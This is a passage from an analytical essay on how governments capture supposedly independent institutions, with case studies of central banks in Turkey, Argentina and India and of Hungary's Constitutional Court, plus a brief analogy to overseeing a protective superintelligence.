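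The statistical model treats each indicator as an imperfect measure of independence, which nobody can observe directly, and estimates how reliable each indicator is. It assumes that a country's independence starts each year at the previous year's level, but allows a jump if the evidence is strong. This helps fill gaps in the data, since 58 percent of the possible readings are missing.

The estimates reflect well-known cases of political capture. Argentina's score rises in the early 1980s and drops abruptly at the end of the decade, when the president began to pack the Supreme Court. Venezuela's falls gradually under Hugo Chávez, who used court-packing and targeted purges. Iran's ordinary judiciary was near the bottom of the scale in 2010, close to Cuba's.

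The indicator that most influences the estimates, however, measures limits on executive power in general, not just those imposed by courts. Cuba's score rose slightly in the late 2000s because that indicator's compilers judged that Raúl Castro had less control over the Politburo than his brother Fidel had. The model is also least certain about countries in the middle of the scale, where a country with a court under attack is likely to fall.

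Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, used these estimates to test which legal protections make judges more independent in practice. Only the rules for selecting and removing judges did, and they worked in combination. A government that can dismiss judges can remove even carefully selected ones after their first unwelcome ruling, while protection from removal will shield loyalists if the government can choose judges freely.

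The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions already checked the executive. The second finding deserves some caution because the estimates of judicial independence draw on a measure of executive constraints. But the main result suggests that the rules for appointment and removal should be settled first, and designed together.

### How long a government must wait

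These indices don't show how quickly a patient government could fill a body with its own people while obeying every rule. Simple arithmetic gives a first answer. If a body has n seats and evenly staggered terms of L years, one seat falls vacant every L / n years. A government that starts with no allies and needs m seats for a majority must wait about

m × L / n years.

The Federal Reserve Board has seven governors with 14-year terms, so a seat opens every two years. Appointing a majority of four takes 4 × 14 / 7 = 8 years, or two full presidential terms. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has 15 judges with nine-year terms, so replacing a majority of eight takes 8 × 9 / 15 = 4.8 years. Parliament elects the judges and sits for four years, so one parliament could not fill a majority of the seats.

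In practice, the wait can be much shorter because custodians often leave early. Cukierman and colleagues found that in most countries and decades, central bank governors served less than their legal term. If Fed governors stayed seven years on average, the wait would fall from eight years to four. A legislature can also shorten the wait by adding seats. Eight new seats on a seven-member board would give whoever filled them an immediate majority.

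The formula also assumes that everyone agrees who holds each seat. After winning the 2015 election, Poland's governing party took control of the Tribunal in much less than 4.8 years, partly by refusing to seat judges the previous parliament had elected.

A government also doesn't always need a majority to influence a central bank. If Drechsel's account of 1971 is right, Nixon got easier money within three years of taking office, mainly by appointing a friend as Federal Reserve chair and calling him often.

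Staggered terms also slow repair. A new government that inherited a captured Tribunal and followed the rules would face the same wait of up to 4.8 years, and the captured majority would keep issuing rulings for much of that time.

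## Removing governors and taking reserves: central banks in Turkey, Argentina and India

A government can take control of a central bank much faster than it could by waiting for staggered terms to expire. Turkey's president dismissed three governors in 20 months. Argentina's president removed a governor who refused to release the bank's foreign reserves. In India, the central bank governor resigned during a dispute with the government, and the bank's payments to the treasury later reached record amounts.

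### Turkey: three dismissals

Turkey insulated its central bank in April 2001, during a financial crisis in which banks were failing and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was attaching conditions to its loans. Parliament made stable prices the bank's main goal, let it set interest rates on its own and stopped it from lending to the treasury. The governor received a five-year term, which the government could cut short only on narrow grounds, such as taking another job or becoming unable to serve. Inflation fell from almost 70 percent at the end of 2001 to under 10 percent three years later.

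In July 2018 Turkey moved from a parliamentary to a presidential system. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had led the country since 2003, used the change to give the president sole power by decree to choose the central bank's governor and deputies, and to cut the governor's term from five years to four. The price stability goal and the ban on lending to the government stayed in the law. The bank would therefore have kept most of its score on an index like that of Cukierman and colleagues, which gives lending limits half the weight.

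Murat Çetinkaya, the governor of Turkey's central bank, had raised its policy rate, at which it lends to commercial banks, to 24 percent to stop a collapse of the lira. President Erdoğan dismissed him in July 2019 in a decree that gave no reason, then said publicly that he had told Çetinkaya several times to cut rates and he had not. Çetinkaya's deputy, Murat Uysal, took over and cut the rate to 8.25 percent within ten months. By November 2020 the lira had lost about a third of its value, and Erdoğan dismissed Uysal too.

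The third governor, Naci Ağbal, was a former finance minister. He raised the rate from 10.25 to 19 percent in four months, and the lira recovered. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase, and the lira fell by as much as 15 percent on the next trading day. His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had sat in parliament for the ruling party and criticized high interest rates in a newspaper column. Kavcıoğlu held the rate for six months, then began to cut it, although inflation was rising. In October 2021 Erdoğan dismissed three other members of the committee that sets the rate.

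| Month | Event | Policy rate (%) | Annual inflation (%) | Liras per dollar (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Çetinkaya dismissed | 24 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| November 2020 | Uysal dismissed | 10.25 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| March 2021 | Ağbal dismissed | 19 | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| December 2021 | Fourth cut in a row | 14 | 36.1 | 18.4 at the worst point |
| October 2022 | Inflation peaks | 10.5 | 85.5 | 18.6 |
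| May 2023 | Erdoğan wins re-election | 8.5 | 39.6 | 20 |
| May 2024 | Second peak, after the policy reversal | 50 | 75.5 | 32 |

The first three rows give the rate and the lira's value just before each dismissal. The inflation figures are official, and some Turkish economists distrust them. ENAG, a group of academics that compiles its own price index, put inflation in October 2022 at about 185 percent.

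Prices rose nearly everywhere in 2022, after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but this global rise explains only a small part of Turkey's inflation. Euro area inflation peaked in the same month, at 10.6 percent.

### Erdoğan's case for low rates

Erdoğan has defended low interest rates by arguing that high rates cause inflation, because firms borrow to produce and pass the interest on to their customers. In 2021 he also said that cheap credit and a cheaper lira would raise investment and exports, which would bring in foreign currency and eventually steady prices. Late that year he added that as a Muslim he would follow Islamic teaching, which forbids interest.

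Erdoğan made a different argument to Bloomberg in May 2018, before the decrees. He said voters blame the president when monetary policy hurts them, so the president should have a say in it. This is the ordinary democratic objection to any custodial body, and it doesn't depend on his views about inflation. Defenders of insulation have to answer that voters are better off when the person they will blame cannot change the interest rate.

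A few economists have suggested a more respectable version of the claim about inflation, that a central bank that holds its rate low for long enough will end up with low inflation. Their reasoning is that over long periods, interest rates roughly equal inflation plus a real return that monetary policy can't change much. If that return is 3 percent, a country with 5 percent inflation will have rates near 8 percent. Most economists reply that inflation would rise out of control first. Borrowers care about interest after inflation, so if prices rise faster while the rate stays the same, borrowing becomes cheaper, people spend more and prices rise faster still. To prevent this, the bank must raise its rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation, a rule known as the Taylor principle.

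*Exchange rate and inflation under weak monetary policy* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee, 2023) uses Turkey to test the standard model that contains this rule. Such tests are usually difficult because central banks change rates in response to the economy, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Turkey's rates moved largely because its government held an unusual belief, which the paper's abstract describes as an "unfortunately clean" source of variation. As the government replaced officials to enforce the mandate to keep rates low, the bank's response to inflation fell below one-for-one and eventually turned negative, meaning that the bank tended to cut its rate as inflation rose.

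The three economists found that the lira no longer behaved like a random walk, in which today's exchange rate is the best forecast of tomorrow's, and that inflation was no longer anchored. They also found that the standard model could explain the broad course of events.

Although the central bank lent cheaply, interest rates on longer-term government debt and consumer loans rose, according to *Unorthodox Monetary Policy Leads to Rising Inflation and a Depreciating Currency*, the same economists' summary for general readers. Lenders expected more inflation and charged higher rates to cover it.

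Those who could still borrow near the policy rate did very well. Someone who borrowed 100 liras at 16 percent, the policy rate at the end of October 2021, owed 116 a year later, but by then 116 liras bought only what 62.5 had bought when the loan began. Savers bore the corresponding loss. To stop them from switching to dollars, the government introduced deposits in December 2021 that compensated holders if the lira fell. These deposits accounted for a large part of the central bank's loss of 818 billion liras in 2023.

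Turkey offers more direct evidence than Drechsel's study of Nixon that political control of a central bank does harm, because the president announced what he wanted and dismissed people who refused. It is weaker evidence about political control in general, because a president with conventional views on inflation could have used the same powers and done much less damage.

### A reversal without new protection

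Erdoğan changed course in June 2023, just after winning re-election. The central bank had been selling dollars to support the lira, and shortly before the vote its net reserves fell below zero for the first time since 2002, meaning it owed more foreign currency than it held. Erdoğan brought back Mehmet Şimşek, a former finance minister whom investors trusted, and appointed Hafize Gaye Erkan, a former executive of an American bank, as governor. He told reporters that his own view of interest rates had not changed but that he had accepted Şimşek's plan.

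The bank raised its rate from 8.5 to 50 percent by March 2024. Erkan resigned in February 2024 over newspaper allegations about her family's influence at the bank, which she denied. Her deputy, Fatih Karahan, took over and kept policy tight.

Turkey's inflation has been slow to come down. It was 19.6 percent in September 2021, when the interest-rate cuts began, and peaked 13 months later. In October 2026, after 40 months of the new policy, it was still 29.77 percent, according to Xinhua's *Türkiye raises 2026 year-end inflation forecast to 29.5 pct* (2026). The central bank now expects 21 percent at the end of 2027 and 13.5 percent at the end of 2028, so on its own forecast inflation will take about five years to return to its September 2021 level. Three months earlier, the bank had forecast 15 and 9 percent for those dates, on the way to a target of 5 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily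 News' *Central Bank to release final Inflation report on Nov 12* (2026).

Karahan attributes the revision partly to energy and shipping costs, which the conflict around Iran has pushed up. But in late November he said that the public's inflation expectations had improved less than the bank had hoped, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Central Bank to maintain tight policy, Karahan says*. Households and firms have watched the president replace governors both to loosen policy and to tighten it. They have some reason to doubt that the present policy will last, because it began when the president changed his appointments and he could change them again.

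### Argentina: who may spend the reserves

A central bank's reserves are the foreign currency and gold it keeps to pay for imports and support the country's currency in a crisis. Argentina's central bank had about $48 billion in reserves in December 2009, when President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered it to put $6.6 billion into a fund for paying the government's debts. She acted by emergency decree, without a vote in Congress.

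The government had a reasonable financial case. The reserves earned less than 1 percent a year, while Argentina, which had defaulted in 2001, would have had to pay well over 10 percent to borrow. On $6.6 billion, a gap of ten percentage points is $660 million a year. The government also had a precedent, since Argentina had used $9.5 billion of reserves to repay the IMF in 2006, when Martín Redrado, who now refused to cooperate, was already governor.

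Redrado replied that he needed legal advice and that Congress should decide. He also feared losing the rest of the reserves to creditors who had rejected Argentina's earlier debt settlements and were looking for state property to seize abroad. A central bank's assets are normally safe from a government's creditors because the bank is legally separate. If the president could take reserves by decree, the creditors could argue that the bank was not really separate from the government. Within days of Redrado's removal, a judge in New York froze a small central bank account there.

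Fernández dismissed Redrado by another emergency decree on January 7, 2010, accusing him of misconduct and neglect of duty. The bank's charter required the government to consult a congressional committee first, but the government said the matter could not wait for Congress to return from its summer break. A federal judge, María José Sarmiento, suspended both decrees the next day, and Redrado went back to work.

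The court order protected him for about three weeks. After police kept him out of the building, he resigned on January 29. The committee then advised removing him, and Fernández appointed the economist Mercedes Marcó del Pont. On March 1 the president withdrew the disputed fund and issued two new decrees for the same total. The bank transferred the money that day, before opponents could go to court.

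The judges delayed the transfer by about seven weeks, which is more than the rules on removal achieved. They could suspend a decree, but they could not keep a governor who no longer wanted to stay or recover dollars the bank had already transferred. In exchange for the dollars, the treasury gave the bank IOUs that the bank could not sell. The bank's assets were unchanged on paper, but it could not use the IOUs to defend the peso.

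### A wider mandate

Two years later the government changed the charter. Since 1992 the bank's main task had been to preserve the value of the currency. A March 2012 law required it to promote monetary stability, financial stability, employment and economic development with social equity, within the framework of the government's policies. Marcó del Pont defended the change as a return to normal. The narrow mandate dated from the 1990s, when Argentina fixed the peso to the dollar, and other central banks, including the Federal Reserve, also have to consider employment.

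The law also loosened two limits on financing the government. It dropped the rule that reserves must back the money in circulation, so the bank's board could decide how much of the reserves the bank needed and release the rest for debt payments. It also raised the ceiling on lending to the treasury, which had been 12 percent of the monetary base (cash plus commercial banks' deposits at the central bank) plus 10 percent of the government's cash revenue over the past year. The new law allowed another 10 percent of revenue in exceptional circumstances, and nobody outside the government and the bank had to agree that the circumstances were exceptional. With a base of 100 billion pesos and revenue of 300 billion, the ceiling would rise from 42 billion to 72 billion.

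It is hard to say how much inflation the reform caused. Private estimates put inflation at around 25 percent a year both before and after it, and close to 40 percent in 2014. The official index showed much less, because the government had taken control of the statistics office in 2007. In 2013 the IMF formally censured Argentina over its data. Voters and Congress therefore lacked a trustworthy official measure of inflation, the figure they most needed to judge the bank.

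The next president, Mauricio Macri, did not restore the old charter. An agreement with the IMF, rather than a domestic law, ended the central bank's lending to the treasury in 2018. The government that replaced him after the 2019 election resumed borrowing from the bank on a large scale during the pandemic. Inflation reached 211 percent in 2023 and peaked at nearly 300 percent in early 2024, a few months after the next president, Javier Milei, devalued the peso by more than half. The government was already overspending when the 2012 law removed an obstacle to paying for it with new money.

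### Milei's charter

Milei promised during his 2023 campaign to abolish the central bank and replace the peso with the dollar, but in office he chose to insulate the bank instead. On November 26, 2026, the Chamber of Deputies passed a new charter by 141 votes to none, with 99 abstentions (Debre, 2026, *Argentina bans its central bank from printing money for the government*). The charter makes preserving the value of the peso the bank's "primary and fundamental mission", drops the employment and development goals of 2012, and bars the bank from lending to any level of government. Inflation had already fallen to 33 percent under the old charter, mainly because spending cuts turned the budget deficit into a surplus. This suggests that a government's budget matters more than its central bank law.

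Congress disagreed over Milei's proposal to require two-thirds of both houses to dismiss the governor. The Senate instead let an absolute majority of its own members dismiss the governor on a proposal from the president, and gave the governor and directors six-year terms, according to M24Digital's *El Senado aprobó la reforma del Banco Central y vuelve a Diputados* (2026). The lower house lacked the votes to restore the original clause. The version that passed requires 37 of 72 senators, whereas Milei's would have required 48 senators and 172 of 257 deputies if every member were present.

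Under the stricter rule, a minority in either house could have kept Milei's appointee, Santiago Bausili, in office against the wishes of a later president. The same clause can thus both insulate a central bank and entrench an appointee. Debre noted that Milei's support was slipping less than a year before he seeks re-election, which fits Ginsburg's insurance model.

The ban on lending has gaps too. It covers direct purchases of new government bonds, but a central bank can still finance a government indirectly, for example by buying the same bonds from investors a day later. A former head of the central bank urged Congress to add limits on indirect financing (Morina, 2026, *Law to reform Argentina's central bank passes lower house*). The charter also leaves the central bank in charge of currency controls and gives no clear rule for responding to inflation.

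The new charter's larger weakness is that it is an ordinary law, and Argentina keeps rewriting its central bank's charter. Burgueño (2026), in the newspaper column *Las cinco reformas que se le hicieron a la Carta Orgánica*, counted Milei's reform as the fifth complete overhaul since the bank's early days in 1935, with changes of direction in 1946, 1992 and 2012. He also reported that Fernández's supporters had already promised to undo the new charter if they return to power in 2027, using an emergency decree, the same instrument used to remove Redrado.

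### India: pressure without dismissal

On October 26, 2018, Viral Acharya, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), opened a public lecture in Mumbai with the story of Redrado's resignation. He argued that governments plan for the next election while central banks have to plan for decades, and that markets punish governments that ignore this difference. He asked for more freedom for the RBI in three areas: its powers over state-owned banks, its control of its own capital, and the scope of its regulation.

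Indian law gives the RBI little protection. The government may remove the governor without stating a cause. Section 7 of the Reserve Bank of India Act also lets it give the bank directions "in the public interest" after consulting the governor. No government had used this power since the bank was nationalized in 1949, but in autumn 2018 newspapers reported that the finance ministry had begun formal consultations under it. The ministry did not confirm this, but said that the RBI's autonomy was essential and that both institutions had to be guided by the public interest.

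The RBI had restricted lending by 11 weak state-owned banks, and the government wanted it to relax the rules because small firms were short of credit. After a large infrastructure lender defaulted, the government also wanted more cash for finance companies. Arun Jaitley, the finance minister, blamed the RBI for ignoring reckless bank lending between 2008 and 2014. That record was a fair reason not to defer to the RBI automatically.

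The government also thought the RBI was hoarding capital. The bank's capital and reserve funds exceeded a quarter of its assets, well above the usual level for central banks, and government economists had argued for years that some of this money could be better used elsewhere. In November, *The Indian Express* reported that the finance ministry had sought 3.6 trillion rupees from the bank. The ministry's top economic official denied this and said it only wanted to discuss how much capital the bank needed.

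Meanwhile, the government worked through the RBI's board, which had traditionally left policy to the governor. In August 2018 the government had appointed Swaminathan Gurumurthy, a commentator with ties to the Hindu nationalist movement behind the ruling party, and Satish Marathe, a cooperative banker from the same movement. It also cut short the term of Nachiket Mor, a director whom the movement had criticized. The changes were lawful. At a nine-hour meeting in November, the board agreed to set up an expert committee on the bank's capital.

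Governor Urjit Patel resigned on December 10, nine months before his term ended, citing personal reasons. The government replaced him the next day with Shaktikanta Das, a retired senior finance ministry official. In February 2019, two months before a general election, the RBI cut interest rates over the objections of Acharya and one other member of its rate-setting committee. Inflation was only about 2 percent, so the cut was easy to defend. Acharya left that summer, six months early.

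### What happened to the RBI's capital

The expert committee, led by former governor Bimal Jalan, reported in August 2019. It divided the RBI's capital into two kinds. Most was unrealized gains from the rising value of the bank's gold and dollars, and the committee said the bank must never pay these gains out. The rest was a buffer built from past profits, which the committee said should equal 5.5 to 6.5 percent of the balance sheet. The RBI could transfer any earnings it didn't need to maintain the buffer.

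The board chose 5.5 percent, the lowest permitted level. This released 0.53 trillion rupees of old provisions. Added to the year's profit, they brought the transfer to 1.76 trillion rupees, up from 0.50 trillion the year before.

| Accounts for | Transfer (trillion rupees) | Buffer (% of balance sheet) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 1.76 | 5.5 |
| 2019–20 | 0.57 | 5.5 |
| 2020–21 (nine months) | 0.99 | 5.5 |
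| 2021–22 | 0.30 | 5.5 |
| 2022–23 | 0.87 | 6.0 |
| 2023–24 | 2.11 | 6.5 |
| 2024–25 | 2.69 | 7.5 |
| 2025–26 | 2.87 | 6.5 |

Critics treat these sums as evidence that the government raided the RBI. *Understanding The RBI Surplus Transfers to Modi Govt* (2026), an opinion piece, compares the 14.3 trillion rupees transferred since Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014 with 2.1 trillion in the previous eleven years. These totals don't account for inflation or the growth of the economy. The buffer also grew from 5.5 to 7.5 percent between 2022 and 2025 while the transfers were rising, which is evidence against a raid on the bank's capital. Much of the money came from higher interest on the RBI's foreign assets and from profits on selling dollars.

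The latest transfer is more open to criticism. *RBI surplus transfer to govt hits a new high* (Kumari and Panda, 2026) reports that the board lowered the buffer from 7.5 to 6.5 percent of the balance sheet, which stood at 91.97 trillion rupees in March 2026. Keeping the buffer at 7.5 percent would have reduced the transfer by 0.92 trillion rupees to about 1.95 trillion, a sharp fall from the year before instead of a record. The decision stayed within the permitted range, which the RBI had widened in 2025 to 4.5 to 7.5 percent.

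Kumari and Panda also reported that sales of foreign reserves had raised the bank's income. When the RBI sells dollars that it bought years ago at a lower price, it turns an unrealized gain, which the Jalan rules bar it from distributing, into profit that it may transfer to the government. The rules therefore protect unrealized gains only while the bank keeps the assets. Central banks have good reasons to sell dollars when their currency is weak, and nothing suggests that the RBI sold them to enrich the treasury.

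### The target that survived

The government has not changed the Reserve Bank of India's inflation target. Since 2016 the law has required the government to set a target every five years in consultation with the bank, and it has chosen 4 percent each time, with a margin of two points either way. In a notice dated March 25, 2026, it renewed the target until March 2031, according to a speech the bank published. A six-member committee sets interest rates. The government appoints three members, and the bank's governor breaks ties.

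Inflation has averaged 4.6 percent since the framework began, compared with 7.5 percent in the four years before, according to an economist quoted in Business Standard's *10 years of inflation targeting* (2026). The target doesn't explain the whole fall, because oil prices collapsed in 2014 and inflation was already near 5 percent before the law passed. The same economist attributed part of it to the government's management of food supplies. But the committee has remained willing to tighten. In October 2026 it raised its main rate to 5.5 percent, according to Business Standard's *RBI MPC raises FY27 inflation forecast to 5.2%* (2026).

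Accountability has worked less well than the target. If inflation stays outside the margin for three quarters in a row, the RBI must explain the failure to the government in writing. It did so for the first time in 2022, and the government kept the report secret. The economist Janak Raj argued in *Govt should have made RBI's 2022 inflation failure report public* (Business Standard, 2026) that the government should have published it. Without the report, the public could not judge whether the bank had made mistakes or had given in to pressure.

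### Comparing the three

| | Turkey | Argentina | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | Low interest rates | Dollars for debt payments, later new pesos for spending | More of the bank's capital, easier rules for weak banks |
| What gave way first | Rules on the governor's appointment and term, then on removal | The rule on removal | The board, through lawful appointments |
| How soon harm showed | One trading day in the lira, under a year in prices | Years, partly because the official index hid it | No clear harm by late 2026 |
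| What brought a reversal | A shortage of foreign currency, once an election was won | Inflation above 200 percent and a change of government | Little to reverse; the target held throughout |

Both governments that dismissed a governor did so without first changing the bank's legal mandate. Turkey's law still named price stability as the bank's main goal when inflation reached 85 percent. This fits Melton and Ginsburg's finding that the rules for selecting and removing judges matter most for judicial independence.

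Detecting the problem quickly did not lead to quick correction. Erdoğan could see what investors thought of Ağbal's dismissal within one trading day, when the lira fell in March 2021, but he continued for another two years. Turkish voters could clearly see the effects in prices too, and they re-elected him. He seems to have changed course because he was running out of dollars, a limit he could not remove by decree. Argentina's government also reached such a limit, but only after a decade. Overseers of a protective superintelligence would have no exchange rate to alert the public to a bad appointment, and a government that controlled the superintelligence might never run out of anything it needed.

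India's case is hard to explain by statute alone. Its government has always been able to dismiss the governor at will and give the bank orders, which is more formal power than Turkey's government had in 2001 or Argentina's in 2010. It used neither power and still got much of what it wanted from the bank's board. It also kept an inflation target that it could lawfully have raised. Low inflation is popular with India's many poor voters, for whom food is the largest expense, and this may have protected the target better than the law did. If so, the protection covers food prices but not the RBI's capital, which few voters will ever notice.

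## Changing how judges are chosen: Hungary's Constitutional Court, 2010 to 2025

Fidesz, the conservative party led by Viktor Orbán, took control of Hungary's Constitutional Court without dismissing any judges, whereas Turkey's president took control of a central bank by dismissing its governors. In April 2010 Fidesz and its Christian Democrat partner won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. In less than four years they changed who picks the judges, how many there are, how long they serve and what they may decide.

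### A court built on distrust

Hungary's communist leaders and their opponents agreed to create the court in 1989, while negotiating the end of one-party rule. Neither side trusted the other or knew who would win the coming election, which fits Ginsburg's insurance model well. According to Halmai's *Dismantling Constitutional Review in Hungary* (2018), the opposition insisted on a court whose rulings parliament could not overturn. Anyone could ask it to review any law, even one that did not affect them. After one such petition, in 1990, the judges abolished the death penalty, which no court anywhere had done before.

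The court had eleven judges with nine-year terms, renewable once. A candidate needed a nomination from a committee on which every party had one member, then a two-thirds vote in parliament. Even a party with two-thirds of the seats therefore needed other parties to agree.

The committee produced a court that was balanced more than neutral. Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, counted only two or three judges in the court's history who were candidates of all parties. When Fidesz took office, the left had nominated four of the sitting judges, the right had nominated four, and one was a compromise candidate. Two seats had been empty for two years because the parties could not agree.

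Critics also disliked the court's ambition. Its first president, László Sólyom, wrote of an "invisible constitution", a coherent set of principles behind the written text that would outlast politically motivated amendments. *The Hungarian Constitutional Court's Place in the Constitutional System of Hungary* summarizes the objections to this activism and the case for "political constitutionalism", the view that elected politicians should have the main say in what a constitution requires. Fidesz also argued for starting again on the grounds that the last communist parliament had adopted the 1989 constitution and had itself called it provisional.

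### New judges, new seats and fewer cases

In June 2010 parliament gave each party places on the nominating committee in proportion to its parliamentary seats. The governing parties could now nominate and elect judges alone, so the two-thirds vote no longer forced them to bargain with the opposition. The best argument for the change was that it ended the deadlock over appointments. Within weeks parliament filled both empty seats on the court, one with István Stumpf, a minister in Orbán's first government, and the other with Mihály Bihari, a former Socialist member of parliament.

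Next, the court's decisions stopped being final. In October 2010 the judges unanimously struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on public employees' severance payments above 2 million forints (about $9,000). The government said its predecessor had used such payments to reward loyalists, though the tax also applied to teachers and doctors. On the day of the ruling, the government proposed to end the court's review of tax and budget laws, except where they breached a few rights, such as freedom of religion, that taxes rarely affect.

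The judges got around this once, in May 2011, when they used one of the remaining grounds, human dignity, to stop a new version of the tax from reaching back five years. They still let it apply to the current year. Szente suggests that the government had more at stake than severance pay, because it was also taking over private pension savings. A ruling against that takeover could reportedly have raised the budget deficit from 3 to about 7 percent of output. The government called the limit on review temporary because it would end once public debt fell below half of annual output. Debt was then about 80 percent of output, and in 2025 it was still above 70 percent.

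A new constitution, the Fundamental Law, followed in April 2011 and raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. The official reason was workload, since the court was about to receive a new type of complaint from individuals. The workload did grow, and *Court-Packing Accomplished* (Szente 2023) reports that these complaints now account for nearly all of the court's decisions. But the new seats also brought the governing party closer to a majority on the court.

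We estimate that the four extra seats brought forward the governing parties' control of the court by about a year and a half. By April 2013, judges whom those parties had chosen alone held eight of the 15 seats. Without the extra seats, they would have held four of 11 and gained a majority only when three older judges left in autumn 2014. The change to the nomination rule mattered more, because under the old rule the governing parties would have needed at least one opposition party's support for each of the eight judges.

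Parliament also took over choosing the court's president, whom the judges had elected from among themselves every three years. German politicians choose their court's president too, but they have to bargain across party lines.

New judges received terms of 12 years instead of nine and could not serve twice. Szente considers this the only improvement in the series, and in principle it is one, because a judge who cannot be re-elected has less reason to please parliament. However, 12 years is three parliamentary terms, so the longer term also kept one party's successors from replacing the judges it had chosen.

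From January 2012, ordinary people could no longer ask the court to review a law that did not affect them. At first, only the government, the ombudsman or a quarter of the members of parliament could challenge a law without being affected by it. The left-wing and liberal opposition could reach a quarter only by joining with Jobbik, a far-right party. Parliament also discarded several hundred petitions that were already waiting. None of the five devices of insulation covers who can bring a case, but these limits matter because a court cannot open cases itself.

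The old right was unusual, and Halmai concedes that one could argue no other democracy had it. In exchange, people gained the right to challenge court judgments that violated their constitutional rights. Szente and Gárdos-Orosz, in *Judicial deference or political loyalty*, treat the new right as partial compensation. The change moved the court's attention from parliament to other judges.

### Moving laws out of the court's reach

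The court kept ruling against the government. In 2012 it struck down both penalties for homeless people who lived in public places and a definition of the family that left out many households. That December it annulled much of the Transitional Provisions, a collection of rules that parliament had declared part of the constitution without formally amending it. It also hinted that it might examine whether the content of an amendment violated basic constitutional principles.

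Parliament responded in March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which put most of the rejected rules into the constitution itself. It also repealed all rulings from before 2012 and limited the court's review of constitutional amendments to whether parliament had followed the correct procedure.

József Szájer, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, called the amendment a technical "copy-paste exercise" that the court had requested. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states, put the matter to its constitutional lawyers, the Venice Commission. The commission's *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013) rejected Szájer's account. The judges had told parliament to decide which of the annulled rules it still needed, not to restore them.

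In its written reply, the Government of Hungary (2013) denied restoring any annulled law and said, for example, that the new clause on homelessness allowed narrower restrictions. It also called the repeal of old rulings mostly symbolic. This claim had some merit, since the judges kept citing old rulings where the two constitutions used the same wording.

The government also had a good argument for the ban on reviewing amendments. Most European courts cannot review the content of amendments, as the Venice Commission itself had noted when writing about Belgium, and Hungary's court had long declined to do so. The Commission accepted this, but objected to combining the ban with a majority that kept writing laws the court had rejected into the constitution. Such a ban does little harm where amendments are difficult to pass, but in Hungary one political bloc could pass them in weeks, so it could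 shield any law from review by putting it in the constitution.

Austrian governments had used the same method. In 1988 Austria's court warned that using it repeatedly might amount to a total revision of the constitution, which an ordinary two-thirds amendment could not achieve. In 2001 it annulled a constitutional provision. Hungary's judges could have taken a similar position in May 2013, when the ombudsman challenged the Fourth Amendment. By then the one-party judges held a majority, and the court ruled that it had no power to examine the amendment's content.

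In December 2013 parliament abolished the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, so its older appointees could serve their full 12-year terms. It had earlier lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out 274 of them in 2012, almost a tenth of the total. It is hard to justify both changes by a single principle about age and judging.

### How the new judges voted

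*Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (2015), by the Eötvös Károly Institute, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, covers 23 politically important rulings from 2011 to 2014. The court ruled at least partly against the government in all ten cases before April 2013. After judges elected by a single party gained a majority, it ruled for the government in ten of 13 cases.

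Szente's 2016 study used a wider sample, all 37 rulings between 2010 and 2014 in which the full court reviewed the new majority's laws and the judges disagreed. The two studies give similar results for most judges.

| Judge elected by the governing parties | Sided with the government, three organizations' cases (%) | Sided with the government, Szente's cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Balsai | 100 | 97 |
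| Juhász | 100 | 82 |
| Salamon | 92 | 90 |
| Pokol | 90 | 91 |
| Szívós | 86 | 89 |
| Dienes-Oehm | 86 | 83 |
| Szalay | 57 | 73 |
| Stumpf | 32 | 45 |

The court keeps its votes secret, so both studies assume that a judge who published no dissent agreed with the majority. The three organizations are critics of Fidesz and picked their own cases. Szente left out unanimous rulings, though including them would have changed little.

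The Fourth Amendment also complicates the before-and-after comparison, because it changed the constitution just before the majority on the court changed and left the judges fewer grounds for striking laws down. The dissents are better evidence that the new members made the difference, because most of the one-party judges had already been dissenting in the government's favor when they were still a minority.

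Partisan voting was not new, either. Judges nominated by the left opposed the government in 85 percent of Szente's cases. Pócza and colleagues (2022) studied rulings from 1990 to 2018 and found that right-leaning courts struck down laws from left-wing majorities more readily, while left-leaning courts treated both sides about equally. Pócza works at a college that the Fidesz government endowed. The old nomination rule had worked by putting partisans of both sides on the bench.

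Packing the court also took time to make it obedient. *Constitutional Judges as Strategic Actors in Hungary*, which uses data from 1990 to 2020, found that in politically important cases the court constrained parliament more in 2010–2013 than in any earlier period, and became deferential only afterward. The judges resisted at first despite threats to merge their court into the Supreme Court, according to Verfassungsblog's *Coping Strategies of the Hungarian Constitutional Court since 2010* (2022).

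The court kept some independence after its majority changed. It struck down a restriction on criticizing public figures in 2014, and Stumpf voted more often against the government that had elected him than for it. The court risked less when it ruled in 2013 against a power to move cases between courts, because the government had already promised to abolish that power.

Since 2016 the governing parties have chosen every judge. Szente's later article describes how the court helped the government while keeping up an appearance of independence. When petitioners challenged a law that threatened the Central European University, founded by the financier George Soros, the judges postponed a decision for years. The university moved to Vienna, and in 2021 the court closed the case as moot.

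In 2016 the government, which had temporarily lost its two-thirds majority, failed to pass an amendment against the European Union's plan to distribute asylum seekers. The captured court then partly made up for the missing votes by announcing that it could review EU law to protect Hungary's "constitutional identity", an idea new to Hungarian constitutional law.

### Cardinal laws

A cardinal law is one that parliament can pass or change only with two-thirds of the votes. If all 199 members vote, 67 can block a change, so a party that loses an election badly can still protect the cardinal laws it passed while in power. According to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), the constitution required cardinal laws in about 35 areas, including family policy and taxation.

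The government replied in 2013 that the old constitution had required about as many cardinal laws. It acknowledged some additions, mainly on the budget and state property. But a new government most needs to act in those areas, and passing the old two-thirds laws had usually required a deal between rival parties. The Council of Europe, summarizing the Venice Commission's opinion, described the mass use of cardinal laws as a way to perpetuate the present majority's choices.

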